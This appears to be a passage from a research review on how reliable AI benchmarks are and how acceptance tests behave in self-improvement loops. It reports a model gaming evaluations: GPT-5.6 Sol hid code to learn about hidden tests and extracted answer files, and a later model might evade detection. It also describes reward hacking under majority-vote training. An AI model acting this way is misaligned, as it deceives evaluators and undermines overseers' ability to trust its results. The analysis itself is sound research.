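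The review covers papers only up to 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that the team reviewed twice. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors in classifying the papers are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical comparison.

### Choosing the highest score

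A model that solves each of 400 tasks with probability 0.6 will get 240 right on average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{400\times0.6\times0.4}\approx9.8$ tasks, or about 2.4 percentage points, so a score of 57% or 63% would be unremarkable.

Suppose a developer makes 100 equally good variants of the model, and the errors in their scores are independent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring variant will therefore score about 66%, and the developer can report a 6-point gain although the model has not improved.

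Variants of one model usually fail on many of the same tasks, which makes the excess smaller. If the correlation between any two variants' scores is $r$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r=0.8$, the excess is about 2.7 points.

Selection also exaggerates real improvements. Suppose the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and their errors are again independent. The winner will appear about 6.6 points better than the average variant. It will really be about 1 point better, so picking the top score was still worthwhile.

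Testing the winner on 400 fresh tasks removes this error, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over to the new ones. The new score still has a standard error of 2.4 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. That changes if the developer dislikes the result, tunes further and tests another winner on the same 400 tasks, because the developer is then selecting on the held-out set too. After ten rounds with no real improvement, the best of the ten scores will be about 3.8 points too high.

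Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on real leaderboards by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not reliably separate the top 13 entries.

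They checked the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The average error in the top score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. However, the correction works only on the entries that a leaderboard lists, so it can't account for the selection a developer makes by trying 100 variants and submitting one.

### How quickly a test set wears out

In practice, reusing a test set often does less harm than the calculation suggests. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models to classify images or sentences. They chose the training settings either on a separate validation set or, against the usual rule, directly on the test set.

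Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing on the test set inflated scores. But in 20 of the 24 comparisons they describe in detail, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On the two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in 41% and 48% of runs. The researchers also cite evidence that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, which corresponds to a high $r$ in the calculation. However, each choice in their main experiment was among only 30 settings, and a developer with an automated search can try thousands.

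A study of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, found little serious overfitting to public leaderboards. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) discuss another possible explanation for such results, which is that competitors respond only to clear new records. A failed submission would then reveal little about the hidden tasks, so it wouldn't help anyone overfit to them.

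This protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack on four collections of language-model tasks. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt, then used the feedback to combine the rules. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on the leaderboard and on held-out tasks averaged 4.1 points in the first version and 8.4 in the second.

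This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A person who tries a few dozen ideas is closer to the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, while a program that keeps proposing changes and reading detailed scores is closer to the attack.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

A model that plays a game or uses a computer needs software to present the task, carry out its actions and manage its memory. Evaluators call this software a harness, and changing it can greatly affect the model's score.

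ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The model's best score was 99.9% in another harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

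The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best score in the standard one. In the standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), which is hard to explain if the score measures only reasoning.

ARC Prize says that the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

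Both positions are reasonable, but scores from different harnesses should not be compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The remaining 37 points of Astra's score came from a change in what the model could remember.

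ARC Prize doesn't treat even a perfect score on its benchmark as proof of general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR summarises a model's ability with its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

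In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, for example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and on another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

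| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of counting the cheating rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting it as failure, METR's usual practice, assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats stealing an answer as equivalent to finding one. Leaving those attempts out assumes the remaining ones are representative, and doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. An estimate of 270 hours is also much longer than any task METR set.

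METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Readers therefore have to judge how well Sol reasons through a week-long task mainly from evidence other than the test designed to measure that.

### Errors and saturation in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so grading is automatic and covers only the answer, not the derivation.

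In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after human review, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A wrong official answer makes a problem look harder than it is, as unfair tests did in SWE-bench. Expert authors and careful vetting evidently don't ensure correct scoring when the problems are this hard.

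Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, appeared in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one early test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 98%, all but one of the problems. The corrections could explain part of the rise, but there are far too few of them to explain most of it.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. A model slightly better than Astra and one vastly better would both score about 100% on Tier 4. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that nearly half of the sixty benchmarks studied in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) were saturated, with older benchmarks more often affected. Saturation usually means that models have improved at the benchmark's tasks,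 but they may not have improved equally at tasks it left out.

### Private, new and altered tasks

Keeping the tasks secret is the obvious way to ensure that a model hasn't seen the answers. FrontierMath is almost entirely private, but OpenAI paid for it and has had access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems Epoch had held back.

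| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If the solutions had leaked into training, the first column should be higher. It is higher for Tiers 1–3 and lower for Tier 4, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though Epoch held back only 20 Tier 4 problems, which gives a standard error of about 11 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate leak.

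When benchmark problems are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors or repeat the test. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selection bias, because a model can score too high by luck on secret problems as well as on public ones.

Evaluators can use tasks written after a model's training ended, as researchers do with each year's AIME. This used to ensure that models hadn't seen the tasks before, but many models can now search the web while they answer. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when the models lost access to Hugging Face, which hosted some of the test data. Evaluators therefore have to keep new tasks off the internet or run the test without internet access.

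A program can also generate an unlimited supply of new tasks with known answers, such as arithmetic problems with random numbers. This works only for tasks whose answers a program can compute. An evaluator could generate a million scheduling puzzles this way, but not a set of realistic decisions about whether to sue.

A model can score lower on new tasks without having memorised the old ones. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, models' accuracy fell by 3% to 15%. According to Fregonara and colleagues, small differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall, and the models kept almost the same ranking.

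Altered copies of known tasks avoid some of this uncertainty, because an evaluator can change only the details that shouldn't matter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Someone who understands a problem about Anna's apples can also solve it about Omar's, so a large drop is strong evidence that the model was relying on something other than understanding. A steady score is weaker evidence that the model understands the problem, because it rules out reliance on the details that changed, as the renaming test did for lists of trains, but not on anything else.

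### Unsolved problems and transcripts

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. If the proof is right, it is much better evidence of mathematical ability than a one-point gain on an old benchmark.

Announced solutions are selected for success. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and without that total readers couldn't tell how often the model succeeds. Evaluators could measure a success rate by fixing a list of open problems in advance and publishing the failures too. They would still need a way to check the solutions, so the list would favour questions with a formal statement or an easily tested answer.

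Transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, contain information that a score lacks. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, evaluators reviewed 160 attempts by models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Those scores show almost nothing about how the two models differ, but an evaluator can use the moves and written reasoning to look for where an attempt went wrong.

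Transcripts can also reveal cheating, but any cheating that evaluators miss counts as success. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. A harness can also hide a model's reasoning from evaluators. ARC Prize couldn't read the reasoning that Astra carried from one request to the next in the harness where it scored 99.9%.

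### The case for a general factor

Each benchmark has faults, but different benchmarks may have different ones. Kearns describes the hope that many imperfect measurements of mathematical reasoning, taken together, should therefore give a better estimate than any one of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, applies this idea more broadly by averaging several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on that index and tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. Readers who also see the index are less likely to assume that Astra improved that much at everything.

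An index makes sense only if its parts have something in common, and these benchmarks do. Zhu analysed Artificial Analysis scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated across models, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component, a weighted sum of the twelve scores, explained 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks, but some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

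This agreement is evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common. A model's scores on eleven of them help a lot in predicting its score on the twelfth, even when the twelfth imitates office work and most of the others are exams. They would barely help if each benchmark measured only its own quirks. A developer has a much better case that a new model is more capable in general if it improves on all twelve than if it improves only on mathematics.

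### What the common factor might be

Correlations between benchmark scores across models don't show that the skills tested depend on one another. Among children aged 6 to 16, those who know more words also tend to run faster, because older children do better at both. Teaching a child new words won't make him faster. Similarly, skills can improve together in later and larger language models because these models usually get more data and better training for everything at once.

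Kearns found that the dominant factor in an older collection of results largely reflected model size. The sizes of newer models are mostly secret, so Zhu used release dates instead, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, so models released at the same time still differ in a general way. But these models are finished products that differ in hundreds of ways. The training experiments changed one thing at a time, so they are better evidence about whether practice in one field helps in another. In those experiments, the gains often didn't extend far beyond the training domain.

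The common factor may not be reasoning, either. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that isolated scores can't support a claim about an ability such as reasoning. Researchers need a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities before they can test whether scores follow the predicted pattern. For example, the theory might predict that two reasoning benchmarks rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

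Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and the prediction failed. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. One benchmark of social bias agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its questions ask, for instance, which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say, so a model can fail through bias or by misreading the text.

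Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, reading comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When they grouped scoring formats only by whether an LLM judge was used, a shared subject no longer predicted greater agreement. They note that they didn't control for a general ability that raises every score. Such an ability could also make reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agree, but it wouldn't so easily explain the effect of format.

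This supports a more serious objection to combined indices, which is that their parts may share a fault that averaging can't remove. As Wei remarks, benchmarks of hard-to-check tasks struggle to become popular. Epoch AI's *AI in math* recommends mathematics as a clear test of reasoning partly because a machine can verify the answers. Even the set of 56 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied excludes any that need human graders or multi-turn conversations. If models are worse at tasks that are hard to score, no benchmark in the set will show it, and the scores will still agree with one another.

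Zhu comes closer to testing generality directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. With the most accurate methods, several factors predicted scores slightly better than one, so a single index loses some information. He didn't hide all four work-like benchmarks at once, which would have been a stricter test of whether exam scores predict performance at work.

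Reiter would rather measure what happens when people use the models. A company could give a new model to some of its programmers at random, leave the rest with the old one, and compare how much working software each group delivers. The experiment needs no answer key, and a model can't have memorised its tasks. Evaluations that have a model carry out a whole research project are also closer to ordinary work than exam questions. But a trial with programmers takes weeks and compares two models in one occupation, whereas an automatic benchmark can score a hundred variants overnight.

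## What an acceptance test can guarantee in a self-improvement loop

In a self-improvement loop, a system proposes a change to itself, the change is kept if it passes an acceptance test, and the process repeats. The change might be new code, a reworded instruction or retrained parameters. A developer who scores a hundred variants overnight and builds on the best one is already running such a loop, with a benchmark as the acceptance test. A false positive can do lasting harm because the changed system proposes the next change.

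For the loop to keep improving the system, the test must reject enough harmful changes to stop them from accumulating and accept enough helpful ones for the system to make progress. It must keep doing both as the system gets better at producing changes that pass.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which has a very strict acceptance test. As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how well the machine does what its designer wants. If the proof system is reliable and its assumptions are true, no rewrite lowers the machine's expected utility.

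The condition is hard to meet because a proof must start from exact statements. A machine that only sorts lists could perhaps prove that a new method returns the same output as the old one in fewer steps. For a language model that gives legal advice, the proof would need three things that nobody knows how to supply: a formal definition of good advice, assumptions about how clients and courts behave, and an argument about how changing billions of parameters affects the model's output.

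Even with a precise definition of utility, some improvements have no proof. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be a program that scores 1. Replacing another program $p$ with $q$ is an improvement exactly when $p$ never outputs 1 on that input. If every such improvement had a proof, we could run $p$ while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually we would either see $p$ output 1 or find a proof that it never does. But no procedure can decide this for every program, for the same reason that none can decide whether any given program stops.

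Moser and colleagues conclude that any test based on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. Such a test could still accept infinitely many others, so this limit alone doesn't stop a Gödel machine from improving. The practical difficulty is finding even one useful proof about a complicated system.

### A candidate that defeats any test

Instead of using proofs, an acceptance test could run the candidate, read its code, ask another model, or do all three. Moser and colleagues therefore allow any automatic procedure that always halts and answers "accept" or "reject". They state in Theorem 1 that no such test is both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting all of them) for all programs.

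The proof uses the same score as before, 1 for a program that outputs 1 on input 0 and 0 for any other. Given any test, it builds a candidate on which that test fails:

1. Start with a current program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that runs the test on itself, to find out whether the test would accept it as a replacement for the current program.
3. Make the candidate output 0 if the answer is "accept" and 1 if the answer is "reject".
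4. If the test accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, which is no improvement. The test is therefore not sound.
5. If the test rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1, which is an improvement. The test is therefore not complete.

Step 2 works because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own full text, even though this may look circular. Step 3 requires the test to always halt, since otherwise the candidate might never get a result from it.

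The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's output for each input, as long as one program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the test accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the test rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and claim no new mathematical technique, but their proof supplies an explicit candidate that defeats the test. They have also published a Lean version of their three theorems.

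### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the test

It would be enough for a loop to find one improvement whenever the system proposes any, without judging every possible change. Theorem 2 shows that no search procedure can always do this, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals.

The proof uses a generator that proposes one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current program. The special candidate runs the search procedure on this same generator. If the procedure selects the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the procedure returns nothing or selects a copy of the current program, the special candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement that the procedure missed.

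Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. A second program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the test accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. The second program would be a sound and complete test with no randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

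A developer could also keep the test secret. The candidate that defeats it still exists, but a system that can't read the test may never produce it. This protection weakens over many rounds, because every acceptance or rejection reveals something about the test, as does any accompanying comment or score.

The theorems don't cover a test that consults a person, because a person is not a computer program in the sense the proofs require. The proofs therefore place no limit on human reviewers, but they don't show that human reviewers are reliable.

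### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by making the task finite. They limit how long each candidate may run, how many proposals go through the test, and how long the system may take to generate each one. They also change the score to count only what a program does within the time limit.

The test can now run every proposal and accept the first one that scores higher than the current program. It accepts only improvements, as measured by this bounded score, and it finds one whenever the list contains one (Theorem 3). The candidate from Theorem 1 is no longer a problem because it has to run the whole test inside itself. That takes longer than the time limit for one candidate, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

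Every real loop has limits of this kind because nobody can run a test forever, so the impossibility results matter less in practice than they might seem. But the guarantees apply to the bounded score, not the true score the developer cares about.

### Four accepted steps that halve the true score

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true score. In an example with eight tasks and a limit of one minute per task, the original system solves all eight but needs 90 seconds for each, so it scores 0 on the test. Each update makes the system fast enough to solve one more task within the limit but unable to solve another. After four updates, it solves four tasks within the limit and can no longer solve the other four.

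| Version | Solved within a minute | Solved in 90 seconds | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even if all the test's decisions about the bounded score are correct, the system can lose half of its ability. This can happen without any candidate trying to deceive the test or knowing how it works.

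Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit. With two minutes per task, the original scores 8 and the final version scores 4, which exposes the loss. The developer has to keep older versions and include them in the comparison. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

A time limit is only one reason a test might miss a loss. A test made up of mathematics problems could also accept change after change that made the system worse at law. The construction shows only that such drift is possible. But the open models that Hu and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern, improving on average in the domains they had trained on and getting worse elsewhere.

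### What the theorems do not rule out

Theorem 1 rules out only a test that is both sound and complete. A test can still accept only improvements while missing some of them, and a loop with such a test can improve a system for a long time. The theorems do not establish how many improvements such a test must miss in practice.

They are also worst-case results. The proof defeats a test by using a candidate built around that particular test, and a programmer who tries a faster sorting method or a different learning rate isn't building one. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests. The worst case is a more serious concern when the system producing the proposals has trained against the test.

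When the test is a benchmark, soundness is a matter of probability. Suppose the current version solves 60% of tasks, and the developer tests both it and the candidate on 400 new tasks. A candidate that is one percentage point worse will still get the higher score more than a third of the time. If the developer requires a lead of at least 7 points, that candidate still passes about 1% of the time. But a candidate that is 3 points better now passes only about 13% of the time, so the loop discards most improvements of that size.

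More tasks would reduce both kinds of error, if someone can score them. Reference answers are scarce for legal advice and research plans, so developers may be tempted to let the model do the scoring itself.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can improve by judging its own answers if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the change in the accuracy of the model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by its own verdicts.

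Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then judges each answer, accepting 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 points. If the model learned to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 64%, even though nobody told it which answers were right.

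In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is right, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{a(1-\rho^-)}{a(1-\rho^-)+(1-a)\rho^+}-a.$$

The gap is positive whenever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepted 80% of each, filtering would leave the accuracy at 40%. If it accepted wrong answers more often, filtering would make the model worse.

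Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of open models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. The smallest models rarely had a positive gap. In mathematics, two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters and the older Llama-2 7B solved some of the problems, but their gaps were zero or below with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. In at least one exception, one of the Qwen models had a gap of 3.4 points with a carefully chosen cut-off. Larger models usually had a positive gap. With some methods, this gap grew steadily with the computation used in the model's original training, once Song and colleagues adjusted for how much room each model had to improve.

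A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a model to check. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models improved substantially by filtering their answers with their own verdicts. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained even one point from filtering, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can't recognise a fact it has never learned.

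Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify that explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it, so a gap for facts does exist at some stages of training. It usually closed as training continued, which may be why well-known facts show little gap. However, Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether models could reject wrong answers supplied by someone else. A self-improving model has to reject its own wrong answers, which may be harder.

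They also replaced an invented fact with a new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new answer as correct. This is a problem for systems that keep learning, because a model in this state can't use its own judgments to filter out obsolete answers.

### Why the gap closes

In the worked example, the wrong answers left after the first round of filtering are the ones the model accepted. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and learns to write only answers it accepts, a second round will reject nothing, so the second gap is zero and accuracy stays at 64%. If its verdicts stayed as accurate as in the first round, a second round would raise accuracy to 83% and a third to 93%.

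Song and colleagues saw something close to this when they repeated the process on the GSM8K word problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. Larger models therefore didn't keep improving for more rounds, although they may have improved more in each.

The models also produced less varied answers. With a few attempts per problem, the chance of at least one right answer rose from round to round, but with many attempts it fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models filtered out some rare correct answers because they failed to recognise them as correct. A better verifier in later rounds can't select these answers if the model has stopped writing them.

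Part of the improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format, rather than from the verdicts. This is why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than their gap could explain. A developer who compared only accuracy before and after training would have attributed the whole gain to self-improvement.

### Majority vote as a reward

A model can also supply a reward without judging answers. The trainer samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as the reference, and rewards every output that matches it. This often helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even if most attempts are wrong.

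*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that, on a single question, training on this reward pushes the policy towards whichever answer was most likely at the start. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 44%. If training makes the model always give its initially most likely answer, overall accuracy rises to 60% without any answer key, but accuracy on the 40 harder questions falls from 20% to zero.

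*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers to each problem. Separate copies of the model were trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on competition problems outside the training data. At its best, each copy was roughly twice as accurate as the untrained model. On two of the training sets, training on the majority answers worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third and largest, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training on the true answers.

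These early gains are less impressive because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21 points on MATH500 from random rewards. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority voting with correct rewards. A comparison with random rewards would show how much the vote itself contributed.

On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. As accuracy collapsed, the reward from the vote rose sharply, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns the highest possible reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. It is an extreme case of an exploit that works on every task.

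*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model, trained on science questions, that received full reward for two final answers that did not match its reasoning. One question asked for a sugar solution of a certain strength. The model's reasoning reached the right amount, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. The other question asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the model again answered 0 after working out the right formula.

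The damage from a collapse may be mostly in the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after a collapse during mathematics training. Models trained by majority vote got much worse at mathematics but did about as well as before on code and general knowledge. Models rewarded for their own confidence got worse on all three. Testing a collapsed majority-vote model only on code might therefore miss the collapse.

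A run can also stall without collapsing. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a Qwen model by majority vote on AIME problems, agreement between its answers quickly reached its maximum and accuracy levelled off. Once all the answers to a question agree, the vote provides no further training signal, even if the answer is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the right moment. This probably works, but it brings back an outside check that is possible only for tasks with known answers. Later methods check for signs that a wrong majority is taking over, or compare the model's answers across reworded versions of the same question. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, safeguards like these reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent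 on the model's own answers.

### Asking a model to improve its answer again and again

In some loops, the model revises its own text while its parameters stay fixed. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, tested this with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Each of the 144 sequences had ten rounds of revision. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact.

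Without the check, edit distance, the study's main measure of how much of the text differs from one version to the next, fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. In the sequences with a check, it rose by 28% just after the check. DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit on self-correction, and Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that one outside check separates a loop that improves from one that makes no progress.

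The edit distances don't support a conclusion that strong. A model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, and a large edit can make an answer worse. The accuracy results are more relevant. On arithmetic and code, accuracy without the outside check stayed level or fell slightly over the rounds, so repeated revision didn't help. DeVilling reports that the text changed more after the outside check, but not that accuracy rose. The models were also small and are now old, and they were told not to add new information, which may have discouraged useful revisions.

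### Closed loops and outside evidence

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple mathematical reason why imitation alone can't improve a model. Suppose a successor $R$ trains on unfiltered outputs from its predecessor $Q$. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

$$H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

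The first term, the entropy of $Q$, measures how varied the predecessor's outputs are, and the successor can't change it. The second term is smallest when the two models are identical, so the best possible successor by this measure is an exact copy. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a filter, a test or new data.

Zenil and colleagues also compared a closed loop with two that received outside evidence. They chose 48 from a list of 11,250 rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits of a sequence, picked a rule that fitted them, and added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. They then measured how well it predicted digits it hadn't seen.

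| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on unseen digits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three loops, the program's rule always agreed with every piece of evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency could not show whether the program was improving.

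The task is very artificial, and the result follows almost directly from the design. In the closed loop, each new digit was the current rule's own prediction, so it could never contradict that rule. In the other loops, the program received 14 true digits, and 14 yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one item from a list of about 16,000. The true rule was also already on the list. The experiment didn't use a language model, and the outside source supplied correct answers, which is much more than the accept-or-reject verdict of an acceptance test. The experiment illustrates why a closed loop can fail to improve, but it is weak evidence about how much outside checking a language model would need.

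Their mathematics says a little more about the amount. Suppose that in round $t$ the new model is a mixture of outside data, with weight $\alpha_t$, and the previous model, with weight $1-\alpha_t$. The share of the original error that remains after $t$ rounds is

$$\beta_t=(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1}).$$

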